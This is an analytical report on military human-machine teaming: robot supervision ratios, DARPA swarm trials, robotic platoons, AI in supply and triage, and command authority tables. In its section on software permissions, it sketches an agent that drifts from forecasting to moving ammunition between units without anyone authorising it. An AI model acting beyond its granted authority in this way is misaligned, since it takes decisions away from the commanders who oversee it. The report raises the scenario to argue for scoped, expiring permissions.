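Ground robots in Ukraine have taken people out of danger, but humans usually still make the decisions. The robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, or about 240 a day. Much of their work is carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, but some robots also fight. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without any infantry. Visser describes a robot armed with a heavy machine gun that held back Russian troops for several months. A human operator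 controlled it remotely. Most Ukrainian ground robots are still remotely operated or only slightly autonomous, according to Military Times.

### How many robots one person can supervise

If each robot needs a full-time operator, an army can keep its soldiers safer but can't field more robots than it has operators. Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise to a required standard. A simple formula estimates it:

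**fan-out = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time a person needs to attend to it) + 1**

Suppose a supply robot drives itself for nine minutes before it meets something it can't handle, such as a fallen tree, and an operator needs one minute to guide it round. The fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or ten. The added one is the robot the operator is helping while the other nine drive themselves.

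The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time, at even intervals. If the driving times and helping times vary at random around the same averages, queueing theory gives an average wait of about two minutes. At any moment, one or two of the ten robots will be standing still, waiting for the operator. With five robots, the average wait falls to about half a minute, so an army should treat the formula's answer as an upper limit.

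Enemy action makes this worse because it affects many robots at once. If a jammer stops all ten in the same valley, the last one waits nine minutes for help, in the open and probably in view of enemy drones. Jamming may also make robots need help every three minutes, with each call taking two minutes. The fan-out is then 2.5, so an operator who could manage ten robots during the approach can manage only two during the attack.

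Fan-out also depends on the decision the operator has to make. If the robots in the first example carry weapons and the operator needs three minutes to verify a target, the fan-out is four. A single figure for "robots per soldier" can therefore be misleading, because a soldier may have time to steer all the robots but not to check what they shoot at.

A sudden increase in the number of robots may be harder for an operator to handle than a large number. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but jumps of eight or more reduced it. This was a simple online task with few participants. Still, if an operator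 is wounded in battle, it would be sensible to divide that operator's robots among several colleagues or hand them over a few at a time.

### DARPA's swarm trials

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise a hundred robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on data from one team that fielded up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, along with simulated vehicles.

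A commander in a virtual-reality headset saw the town as a model on a table. The commander loaded a plan or chose a tactic, such as searching the outside of a building. Software could pick the vehicles, which then planned their own routes. Oregon State University reports that Julie Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play. On one day, eight tactics sent out the first wave of vehicles. The team got far beyond the usual limits on fan-out because the commander attended to tactics rather than to each vehicle.

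The researchers used heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 per cent, were above the threshold for overload. Like the fan-out formula, this average does not show the difficult periods. In the first 35 minutes of the spectators' day, when the commander launched as many vehicles as possible, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. Some of the worst moments came when vehicles blocked one another. The longest period of overload lasted more than three and a half minutes, while the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

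On the main days of measurement, 81 to 93 of the swarm's one hundred vehicles were real and the rest were simulated. On the spectators' day, the commander used 103 different vehicles after the first 35 minutes, but not all at once. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The researchers could not track the commanders' eyes because of the headset, so they estimated visual workload with a model.

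One person gave the swarm its orders, but others changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and set up the network. A second OFFSET paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divides the human work into five roles. In that team, the commander set objectives and a separate operator turned them into tactics.

The exercise also made the decisions easier than they would be in combat. Printed tags marked enemies and civilians, so nobody had to tell them apart by appearance or behaviour. The team measured the commanders' workload, which does not show whether they would have approved the right attacks. The swarm also needed a working network, and on one windy day repeated network failures and the restarts that followed disrupted operations for about an hour and a half. OFFSET is therefore good evidence that one trained person can direct the movement of a large swarm while the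 radio works, but very weak evidence that the same person could approve all its shots.

### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with a pilot

Air forces are developing uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters. A pilot directs a few of these "loyal wingmen", which can fly ahead to scout, jam radars, strike or act as decoys. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) lists active programmes in the United States, Australia, China, Russia, Britain, Turkey and India. The US Air Force first flew prototypes of two uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, in 2025.

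The fan-out formula helps explain why one pilot may direct only a few wingmen. If a wingman can fly alone for eight minutes and then needs one minute of attention, a full-time operator could handle nine. A pilot who spends two-thirds of the time flying and fighting can handle only three. The wingmen must therefore keep formation, avoid collisions and react to missiles by themselves. In an American demonstration called Have Raider, an aircraft planned and flew a strike mission and responded to changing threats, according to its maker, Lockheed Martin (cited by Visser).

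Putting the human nearby also makes jamming less of a problem. A wingman 10 km from the pilot can use a short, directional link, which is harder to jam than one that runs hundreds of kilometres to a ground station. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* reports that the US Army plans to test a similar arrangement in South Korea, where attack helicopter pilots will directly control drones' sensors to find targets over the horizon. However, this approach puts the person who decides back within range of enemy missiles, and that person will have little attention to spare for other decisions during an attack.

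### The US Army's robotic platoons

The Army's ground units have so far needed many more people per robot than OFFSET did. In its experimental platoon of 18 soldiers, each armed ground robot had an operator and a team leader who also served as gunner, according to Young and Winstead. The robots had limited range, though a drone acting as a radio relay extended it. The platoon also had to manage its radio frequencies to keep its equipment from jamming itself. DVIDS's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* reports that during exercises in July 2024, a cavalry platoon tried to run four robotic combat vehicles from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third control vehicle.

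More recent trials suggest some improvement. A squad-sized unit operated ten FireAnts, small four-wheeled robots that weigh about 27 kg, according to El Español's *EEUU ensaya el blindado del futuro* (2026). Military Times describes a two-week simulation in which 13 soldiers ran a mixed force of ground robots and aircraft against human opponents. The soldiers reported that their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

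| Trial | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, 2021 | One commander, plus a support team | 81 to 93 real vehicles on the main days, plus simulated ones |
| Experimental platoon, 2024 | Two soldiers per armed ground robot | Three armed robots, plus scout robots and drones |
| Cavalry platoon, 2024 | Crews of three control vehicles | Four robotic combat vehicles |
| FireAnt trial | A squad-sized unit | Ten small robots |
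| Army simulation, 2026 | 13 soldiers | Two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and shared drones |

The Army intended to field its first regular platoons of soldiers and robots, called Human Machine Integrated Formations, in 2027. One type was for armoured units and the other for infantry. Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027* describes a three-step plan. In the first step, soldiers would steer most robots by remote control from fairly close by. In the second, starting in fiscal 2027, more autonomy could reduce the number of operators and let them stay farther back. The third, running to fiscal 2030, would add attacks and autonomous supply.

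The plan was in doubt by December 2025. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that its head of acquisition would decide in 2026 which parts of the plan were worth keeping, according to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025). The outcome is unclear from public sources. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a February briefing by the office that now manages this work, makes autonomy for whole formations the top priority but does not name the programme.

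Since then the Army has planned larger units. In October 2026 it ordered priority autonomous systems, including combat vehicles and artillery, into the field by fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Its corps are to test robotic companies for tasks such as armoured reconnaissance and clearing obstacles. Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026) reports that the Army has drawn criticism for closing a 600-member drone battalion in Europe less than a year after creating it. The Army's commander in Europe said it preferred to spread drones across all its units. The 2027 date is therefore best treated as the date in the original plan, and the corps trials have yet to show whether any of these units work.

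### Whether speed makes autonomy necessary

Many people argue that war is becoming too fast for human decisions. A more serious version of this argument is that if one side's machines strike within seconds while the other side's wait for human approval, the slower side will keep losing equipment until it drops the approval too, even if both sides would rather have kept it. The number of machines adds to the pressure to reduce human control. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, two retired US Army leaders cited by Military Times, argue that a brigade can't use more robots if every vehicle needs a soldier constantly at the controls.

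The argument is convincing for a missile that will arrive in 29 seconds, but much less so when the human decision takes up only a small part of the operation. A ground robot that drives 3 km at 10 km/h needs 18 minutes to reach its target, so a minute spent on approval makes the attack less than 6 per cent longer. Visser's imagined strike mission also gives the pilots time to think, so it does not address the case of the ten missiles.

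Targets that soon disappear, such as a rocket launcher that fires and drives away within a few minutes, fall between these cases. A drone that can circle over the launcher gives a person time to look before approving the attack, but it also gives the enemy longer to shoot the drone down. Designers can also speed up everything except the decision to fire. In a DARPA test at Fort Knox, four ground robots moved and detected targets autonomously, but an operator had to approve any engagement, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

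The radio link may fail before a person can respond, so the order must already state whether the weapon then breaks off or continues its attack. Breaking off may lose only a cheap drone. But if the drone was about to stop a tank attacking a trench, soldiers in the trench may be killed or wounded. Whoever sets the rule should compare both kinds of loss for each type of mission, and should be much more willing to let a weapon continue against a tank that a pilot has already selected than against a target it finds afterwards on its own.

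Defenders can also reduce their need for instant decisions. Smoke, decoys and a spare bridge make a single hit less disastrous, so a crew can more safely hold fire when it is unsure of a target. A defensive gun restricted to incoming objects also puts fewer people at risk from a mistake than a weapon that searches for targets on the ground, though it can still hit a friendly aircraft.

An army should find the point at which its officers can no longer approve each shot in time before an enemy does, because an enemy will look for it. If an officer at the river needs ten seconds to judge each target, they can handle 38 propeller-driven drones arriving together from 20 km away, but only one fast missile. For a larger raid, the brigade needs more officers, earlier warning, or a gun that somebody has already authorised to fire by itself.

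## Supply, medical care and leadership

A gun defending a bridge needs ammunition, mechanics and a crew willing to stay beside it under fire. Debates about autonomous weapons seldom cover these needs, although supply is among the easiest work to hand to machines and leadership among the hardest. A shell is equally useful whether a person or a program sent it, but soldiers' willingness to obey an order to cross a river under fire may depend on who gives it. Medical care lies between the two, because a machine can measure a patient's pulse but somebody still has to decide which patients wait for treatment.

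### Forecasting, repair and delivery

Supply staffs begin by forecasting what each unit will use. Suppose a battalion fires an average of 200 shells a day, with a standard deviation of 60, and a delivery takes four days. It will fire about 800 shells while it waits. If each day's firing is independent of the last, the battalion needs about 1,000 shells to have a 95 per cent chance of not running out before the trucks arrive. But one day of heavy fighting often leads to another, which raises the figure towards 1,200. Software can find such patterns in old records if those records resemble the coming battle, but an army that has mostly trained in peacetime has few records of that kind.

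Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair records to replace a part shortly before it would break. In 2002, the Pentagon told the services to start doing this. Twenty years later, GAO's *Military Readiness* found that the services had made little progress until recently and that the Pentagon had no firm plans for measuring results. Data is not the main shortage. First Lieutenant Ashley Collins writes that Army systems gather maintenance and supply records from across the force but that much of this data is underused.

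Luckenbaugh (2026), in *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*, reported in May that parts shortages, repair delays and a lack of trained mechanics have reduced the share of US weapon systems fit for their missions, and that the Pentagon has turned to AI for help. It is hard to know how many breakdowns such software prevents, because once a mechanic replaces a part it has flagged, nobody learns whether that part would have failed. An army could find out by leaving some of the flagged parts in training vehicles, where a breakdown would do less harm.

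Even when software predicts breakdowns well, someone has to decide which vehicles to pull out for repair. Suppose ten of the brigade's hundred vehicles will break down in the next week, and the software flags eight of them along with nine sound ones. If the mechanics pull out all 17, the brigade starts the crossing 17 vehicles short to avoid eight breakdowns. The workshop can make this decision in a quiet week, but the commander should make it on the eve of a crossing, because one of those eight vehicles might stop in the middle of the bridge. Lieutenant General Mohan (2026) makes this point in *Readiness at the Speed of War*, which calls maintenance a warfighting capability that shapes a commander's freedom of action.

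Route-planning software scores each stretch of road and picks the route with the lowest total. If one road takes 40 minutes with a 10 per cent chance of losing a truck, and another takes 70 minutes with a 2 per cent chance, someone has to tell the program how much delay to accept for each percentage point of risk avoided. The two roads score equally at 3.75 minutes. When the truck has a driver, this setting determines how much risk to the driver's life is accepted to save time, so a commander should choose it. When the truck is uncrewed, only the vehicle and its cargo are at risk, and the faster road may be better.

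That is one reason officials have wanted to start with supply. In 2023 Willie Nelson, an Army research official, called logistics "ripe for autonomous operations" (Thompson, 2023, *Army to strengthen data integration, AI capabilities ahead of 2040*). Driving across country used to be the obstacle, but in late 2025 vehicles from DARPA's RACER programme crossed complex terrain without human intervention, using software that needs neither GPS nor a pre-mapped route (Daigle, 2026, *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*). Ukraine's supply robots work under fire every day, but mostly by remote control.

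Resupply by air is less advanced. In August 2026, DARPA held a contest for drones that could lift four times their own weight, and no team succeeded, although the runner-up reached 3.64 times, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Avidrone’s Katana Wins DARPA Lift Challenge, Company Plans Commercialized Version*. Robots also need supplies and repairs. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) recommend that Britain and the United States prioritise uncrewed supply and predictive maintenance, but warn that maintaining the machines could create jobs that are hard to automate.

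### Which unit goes short

Supply forecasts and routes become command decisions when supplies run short, and an enemy will try to cause shortages. The U.S. Army's *A New Era in Army Maintenance* predicts that attacks on the supply chain will make it nearly impossible to deliver critical parts.

Suppose three battalions at the river need 1,200 shells for tomorrow and the trucks can bring only 900. Software can instantly divide the 900 shells under any rule it has, but different rules lead to very different battles.

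| Rule | Crossing battalion (needs 600) | Flank battalion (needs 400) | Near-bank battalion (needs 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share for everyone | 450 | 300 | 150 |
| Crossing first, the rest in proportion | 600 | 200 | 100 |
| As many units as possible fully supplied | 300 | 400 | 200 |

The last rule would look best on a readiness chart because two of the three units would be fully supplied, but the crossing battalion would attack with half its shells. The second rule supports the attack but may lead to deaths on the flank or force the battalion there to withdraw. The right choice depends on what the commander is trying to achieve and whom the commander is prepared to put at risk, which can't be determined from data on shells and trucks.

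Commanders and their staff may not notice that supply software contains a rule for dividing stock among units. A contractor sets a sensible default, such as equal shares, and the supply section uses it for months because there is enough for everyone. When a shortage begins, some units go without under a rule the commander never chose. The commander should therefore choose the rule before a shortage and require the software to alert headquarters whenever any unit would fall below a stated level.

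Supply officers also know things about people that may not appear in the records. If one battalion always asks for twice what it needs, an experienced officer discounts its requests. Software could learn to do the same, but when the battalion does need that much, its commander has to be able to reach a person and argue the case.

### Finding and sorting the wounded

Triage is the quick assessment of patients to decide who needs care first. Medics usually start with the worst injured, but when there are too many casualties, they may start with those whom a simple treatment would save.

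Suppose a medical team has one hour, in which it can treat either one soldier whose chance of living would rise from 10 to 60 per cent or three whose chances would each rise from 70 to 95 per cent. Treating the three would save 0.75 lives on average, compared with 0.5 for treating the one. Many medics would choose the three. Others would refuse to leave the soldier who will very likely die without treatment, and medical evidence alone cannot show that they are wrong.

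Machines have become very good at finding the wounded, which has to happen before anyone can sort them. DARPA held the final of its Triage Challenge in Texas in November 2026, with actors playing the casualties. The winning team, RoboScout from the University of Maryland, used drones and robot dogs to locate people and estimate their pulse and breathing. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026) describes how the team sent medics a map with colour-coded pins showing who most needed help. Medics working with the robots found every casualty, while those working alone found about half, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026).

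The comparison is useful because each scenario had a time limit and the baseline was two medics without robots. But the drones mapped the scene before the medics arrived, as TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* explains, so the assisted medics had a head start. Human operators also steered the robots by hand for almost 40 per cent of each run. At the river, those operators would need cover and a radio link.

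The result is weaker evidence about diagnosis. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* reports that RoboScout detected three casualties who seemed stable at first but were getting worse from internal bleeding. However, those patients were simulated, and actors can't reproduce a failing pulse. Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor who runs the programme, said the teams' models still need checking against data from real trauma patients.

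### In the Moment

Better sensors won't settle disagreements between experts. According to DARPA (2025), its In the Moment programme focuses on difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, not on tasks with a clear right answer. Its researchers are studying whether people will hand such decisions to a machine that shares their priorities.

The researchers first measure a medic's priorities. In one set of problems, the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five actions, and the answers show how strongly the medic favours saving the most lives. The researchers then build AI systems that decide in the same style or a different one. The medic reviews each system's decisions without knowing that a machine made them, rates how trustworthy the decisions are, and says whether they would delegate to that decision-maker. An alignment score compares the medic's pattern of choices with the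 machine's.

The early results were mixed. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) report in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* that alignment did not significantly predict trust in a trial with 32 medical staff. The team had used about 12 problems per priority, although its own analysis suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the priority of saving the most lives, but did not reliably do so for the priority of survivors' expected quality of life. The team then rescored the same data with a new method and found the effect for both priorities. Because the team developed this method after seeing disappointing results, it needs to be tested on new people.

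*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a later study by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, provides some of that. It tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, on four different priorities. This time alignment did predict trust, but weakly. The correlation was about 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When the medics had to choose between an aligned AI and an unadjusted one, they picked the aligned one 85 per cent of the time.

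The choice was between two machines, so the 85 per cent doesn't show that medics would hand over most of their decisions. It could easily be misread that way, particularly because *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an account by Kitware, one of the contractors, gives 85 per cent as DARPA's goal for the share of decisions people delegate in the second phase. British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025, but the government's account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, gives no findings.

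So a machine can imitate a particular medic's priorities, and medics trust it somewhat more when it does. None of these studies shows that more patients would live. A medic may also trust a machine because it shares the medic's faults. Two of the four priorities in McVay's study were how much a medic favours patients from their own unit and how much they consider whether patients were to blame for what happened. *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on software for adjusting such systems, gives an example of the second. An unadjusted model treated a thief first because his or her injuries were more serious. After the researchers set the model to reward moral merit, it put the person who had tried to stop the thief first.

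On a battlefield the thief might be a wounded enemy soldier. The Geneva Conventions allow only medical reasons to decide who is treated first, and the ICRC specifically rules out nationality. A machine that copied a medic who puts friends first could therefore copy a breach of the law. An army should adjust its systems only on questions the law leaves open, such as whether to stay with one patient or search for more.

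The public may not expect a triage system to be biased. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized*, participants described autonomous programs as unbiased more often than they did humans. But whether a triage system is biased depends on who set its priorities.

### Mass casualties without a doctor

The alternative to medical software will often be someone with very little training. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* reports that drones have disrupted evacuation by helicopter. Wounded soldiers may therefore wait longer near the front, where medics are also among the dead and injured. If a corporal has twenty casualties and no medic, the software should be compared with what the corporal could do alone, rather than with a trauma surgeon.

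In May 2026 the US Army tested wearable sensors from six companies during an exercise in Poland, looking for tools that could warn both medics and other soldiers of hidden bleeding, according to Hepburn in *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army’s Innovation Engine*. The sensors' output needs to be simple. *Triage in Action* reports that in 93 per cent of the military mass-casualty cases it reviewed, responders did not use the formal system of coloured tags and five categories, preferring to sort people into urgent and not urgent.

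The software should find the wounded for the corporal, keep checking them, and recommend whom to treat next. Senior medical officers should decide in advance which priorities it follows, so that a soldier's chances don't depend on which medic's profile somebody loaded. The software must let itself be overruled by the corporal, who may know that the only truck has just been hit. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* points out that military triage can change with the tactical situation.

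Classifying a patient as beyond help requires a stricter rule. If anyone with medical training is within reach, even by radio, that person should confirm the classification. If nobody is, the software may put the patient last in the queue, but it should keep reassessing, because the patient may have a chance if a surgeon arrives.

### Asking people to risk their lives

The case for human leadership is that soldiers follow orders partly from fear of punishment, and the rest of their willingness comes from things a machine lacks. For example, a captain who has to get a hundred soldiers into boats can board the first one. The captain is then risking death if the plan fails, which is evidence that the captain believes in it. Software has no life to risk, so its orders can't provide that evidence. The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who studied German soldiers of the Second World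 War, concluded in 1948 that loyalty to the small group around them had done more than Nazi ideology to keep them fighting.

Soldiers also obey generals who don't share the danger of an assault. With these more distant commanders, soldiers rely more on being able to hold them to account. In the US forces, someone who believes a commanding officer has wronged them can complain to a higher officer. A soldier facing minor punishment can usually put their case to the commander in person, or refuse the punishment and demand a court-martial. These rights are worth little unless the person who hears the soldier can be persuaded and can suffer for a bad decision.

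Shared risk matters most in platoons and companies, and answerability matters at every level. Machines may help leaders most by reducing how often they have to ask soldiers to take on dangerous jobs. For example, a captain who can send robots across dangerous ground first needs fewer volunteers.

Soldiers form attachments to machines. Frazier and colleagues expect morale and welfare to remain a human function, but they also call strong bonds between soldiers and machines virtually certain. People sometimes tell machines things they hide from other people. In a 2017 study led by the psychologist Gale Lucas, soldiers back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to an animated interviewer on a screen than they had on the military's official health form. A likely reason for their openness is that the interviewer had no power over them. If it also recommended promotions,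 soldiers would have the same reasons to keep quiet as they have with a captain, so the finding may not weaken the case for human leaders.

People also follow machines. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes experiments in which people had to decide whether figures in images were enemies or civilians. When a robot randomly disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases. That is a serious warning about machine advice, but participants risked nothing by changing an answer on a screen, while a soldier who follows an order to get into a boat may die. US military cadets' preference for teams in which people direct the machines is more relevant to leadership.

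People object to some decisions by software more than others. *Artificial fairness* asked 642 people about imaginary police decisions, some made by officers and some by an algorithm. They trusted the officers' decisions more overall, but the gap came almost entirely from decisions about whole areas rather than individuals. Whether the decision had worked mattered more than who made it. Soldiers might similarly come to accept software that assigned leave or guard duty fairly, without wanting it to send them into combat.

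### Promotion, discipline and welfare

Armies already use software to look for patterns in personnel records. Army Vantage, the data system that covers logistics, also shows commanders personnel trends. The best evidence that such tools can help comes from suicide prevention. In 2015 the epidemiologist Ronald Kessler and colleagues used machine learning to rank US soldiers' risk of suicide after psychiatric hospital treatment. The 5 per cent of hospital stays with the highest predicted risk preceded 53 per cent of the suicides over the following year. An army can use such a ranking to decide whom to visit first, but a doctor or a sergeant still has to make the visit. The score must stay out of promotion files, or soldiers will avoid the hospital.

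Software could compare disciplinary punishments across a division and show, for example, that one company punishes lateness twice as severely as another. The commander who punishes a soldier should still hear the soldier's explanation personally.

US law requires a board of at least five officers to select regular officers for promotion, so a program can't replace the board. But it could summarise or rank the files the board reads, which may influence the result as much as a vote. A program that learns from past promotions will favour the kind of officer past boards favoured. If those boards rewarded commanders of tank units, the program may underrate a captain who is excellent with robots when the army is choosing its colonels for 2040. Boards that use such a program should read a random sample of the files it ranks lowest and record how often they disagree with it.

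## Orders, headquarters and training

A lieutenant guarding a bridge with an automated gun needs to know whether the gun may fire by itself, who can stop it, and what to do if the radio fails. An army's careful study of which functions should stay with commanders is of little use until the lieutenant has those answers in instructions short enough to follow under fire.

### A table of authorities

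The brigade can list its twelve crossing decisions in a table, one per row. Each decision should have a single post as its approver, with a named deputy, because "the staff" can't answer for a decision. The events that return a decision to a person should be ones a sentry or sensor can detect, such as an approaching helicopter, rather than a vague condition such as "if the situation changes". The posts and numbers below are illustrative, and a real brigade would take its own from doctrine and its rules of engagement.

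| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Limits of place, time and target | What sends it back to a person | If the link or data fails | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where to send scout drones first | Software | Intelligence officer, once for the whole search | Far bank to 10 km; until the first boats leave; unarmed drones only | Loss of a drone | Drones fly home | Areas searched and skipped |
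| 2. Real vehicles or decoys | Software | Analyst | Far-bank vehicles; images under 30 minutes old | New images of the vehicle | Analyst uses stored images and marks the result "unverified" | Analyst's view, software's answer, final label |
| 3. Which site to bridge | Staff write one option, software the others | Commander | Two surveyed sites; choice by midnight | Enemy guns in range of the chosen site | Staff plan on paper maps | Options and reasons |
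| 4. When to start | Operations officer, using software's readiness forecast | Commander | 5 to 7 a.m. | A neighbouring unit's change of timing | Nobody starts without the commander's voice order | Readiness figures at the time |
| 5. Which position to strike first | Fires officer, using software's ranking | Commander | Positions in range of the bridge; no protected sites | A new report on a listed target | Fires officer ranks the last verified list by hand | Full ranking, including targets not shown |
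| 6. Whether to permit the strike | Fires officer, with legal advice | Commander or named deputy | One target at one location, for 10 minutes | Civilians nearby, signs of surrender, movement of the target | No strike | Evidence the approver saw, time spent on it |
| 7. How to shift the smoke | Software | Engineer officer sets limits | Over the river only; until the last boat lands | Smoke over the aid post; stock below a quarter | Crew work the generators by hand | Wind, settings, stock |
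| 8. Which drone to shoot down first | Gun's software | Air-defence officer sets limits | Within 2 km, below 300 m, flying towards the bridge; 5 to 9 a.m.; not in the friendly corridor | A crewed aircraft due within 10 minutes | Gun stops; crew aim by hand | Tracks, shots, name of supervisor |
| 9. How to hold the bridge in line | Software | Bridge commander sets limits | Steering only, while the bridge is in use | Strain at 80% of the safe maximum | Traffic stops; boat crews steer | Strain and corrections |
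| 10. Ambulances or fuel trucks | Software | Crossing-site commander, with the senior medic | Vehicles now in the queue | Any change that delays a casualty | Ambulances go first | Crossing order, who waited |
| 11. Whether the bridge can reopen | Software calculates a safe load | Engineer officer, after inspection | One weight class, until the next hit | New damage | Bridge stays shut | Inspection and load |
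| 12. Whether to call the crossing off | Operations officer; software reports agreed warning signs | Commander | No machine may halt or recall units | Bridge out for an hour; losses above a set level | Deputy decides after 15 minutes without contact | Warning signs and reasons |

In rows 1, 7, 8 and 9, a person sets limits beforehand and the machine chooses within them. A person makes the other eight decisions each time, though software prepares most of them.

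For every row, the brigade has to decide what happens when the person responsible doesn't respond. Nobody fires if the commander doesn't answer a request to strike, but the air-defence gun keeps firing within its limits if its officer is silent, because the officer has already authorised it to fire. The gun stops if it loses contact with the officer, so an enemy could stop it by jamming the link. The brigade can prevent this by running a cable to the gun or putting the officer beside it. It could also let the gun fire without a supervisor, but the gun would then probably lose its exemption from senior review under Directive 3000.09.

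The order should also have an entry for the software, stating the model's version, who may change it and how to restore the old one. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should control which version of a model it runs, because a supplier's update can change what the model recommends. They propose a design but do not test it. At the river, for example, an overnight update could reorder the targets in row 5 while every name in the table stayed the same.

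### Writing intent for a machine

A commander might write, "Get the brigade across by noon and keep the bridge open for the division behind us." A captain knows that this doesn't permit shelling the village beside the road. Simple software can't infer that. Language models infer a great deal, often sensibly, but they may fill in what an order leaves out without marking the additions, and then the commander can't tell which parts of a plan came from the order and which the model inferred.

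AI agents can also leave gaps in their instructions unfilled. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which AI agents wrote a planning briefing without risk assessments. The experimenters traced the omission to their own instructions. A trained officer would probably have included them anyway.

The commander therefore has to write down much of what a captain would supply. For the software that proposes the queue at the bridge, the intent might read:

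- **Purpose:** The division can start using the bridge at noon.
- **Priorities:** Casualties who need surgery cross before fuel. Delay the lead battalion by up to 20 minutes to achieve this.
- **Never:** Propose a vehicle above the posted weight limit, even if the brigade will miss the noon deadline.
- **Assumption:** Both approach roads are open. If one closes, ask for new instructions.
- **When unsure:** Keep the last approved order and alert the crossing-site commander.

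Nobody can list every unstated expectation, so the commander should test the intent before relying on it. Army subordinates already brief their plans back to the commander who gave the order. The staff can similarly ask the software what it would do in six awkward cases, such as an ambulance that is also carrying ammunition. A surprising answer means the intent needs another line. The staff should then run the same cases in a simulation, because the software may not do what it predicted.

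In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) describes running dozens of agents on home computers to find underpriced hardware, and reports learning to give them workable intent only after failing and refining it. A bad instruction in that hobby costs money, but one in a military operation could do more harm, so a unit would need to make its early mistakes in exercises.

With "playbook" control, a commander has less to write during a battle. The commander picks a rehearsed play, such as "search the far bank", and the machines work out the details, as they did for the commander of DARPA's swarm. Frazier and colleagues think it will probably suit a mixed force best, and quote Jaclyn Hoke of Collins Aerospace, who calls it "playbook autonomy". An army can test a play hundreds of times with its limits built in, and a commander can order it in one word over a weak radio link. The consultancy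 Nous Group's *Military Command and Control evolution in an age of human-machine teaming* suggests similar modes for uncrewed craft, including transit, self-defence only, and "weapons free" inside a fenced area.

However, an enemy who has seen a play several times will prepare for it. Some situations will also fit no play, so the playbook should specify what the machines do then, usually stop and ask for instructions. Playbooks therefore work better for searching and moving than for decisions like calling off the crossing.

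### Authority through software permissions

A table of authorities can guide people, but it does not stop software from doing whatever its account permits. Suppose a supply officer sets up an agent to forecast ammunition use and runs it through the officer's own account, which can also submit requests and move stock. The agent only forecasts in the first week. In the second, the officer is short of sleep and lets it submit routine requests. By the third, it is moving shells away from the battalion on the flank and units treat its messages as orders, although nobody decided that software should choose which unit goes short.

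Agents in a headquarters clearly shouldn't inherit all of a user's permissions, a question raised in *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends granting access only for the task and its duration, limiting what the agent may do with it, and narrowing it further whenever one agent passes work to another. The forecasting agent could then read stock records but not change them. Technicians should set each agent's permissions from its row in the table and have them expire when the crossing ends.

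An agent with read-only access can still influence decisions. Richard and colleagues note that fielding agents changes who decides what. An agent that stops consulting drone video may give a different answer about decoys without exceeding its permissions. The log should therefore show which sources the agent used and which it ignored.

Staff can also come to treat software's advice as a commander's decision. The 2nd Cavalry Regiment built an AI persona of its commander, Colonel Neal, to give the staff insight into his thinking when he was absent, according to From the Green Notebook's *My Commander Is Available 24/7*. The persona could help a captain predict the colonel's questions. But if a major accepts a risk because the persona approved of it, the major has let software make a command decision, and the colonel may never hear of it. The regiment should bar the persona from answering anything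 the table reserves for the colonel.

In another Army training exercise, staff summaries rarely exceeded three pages before the staff used AI. With AI, they averaged 20 pages and included updated commander's intent and guidance on reallocating close air support, Small Wars Journal reports. Little has changed if the software only repeated guidance that officers wrote, but if it wrote the guidance itself, subordinates may have followed new orders from a summary that few people would have read closely at that length.

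### How many people a headquarters needs

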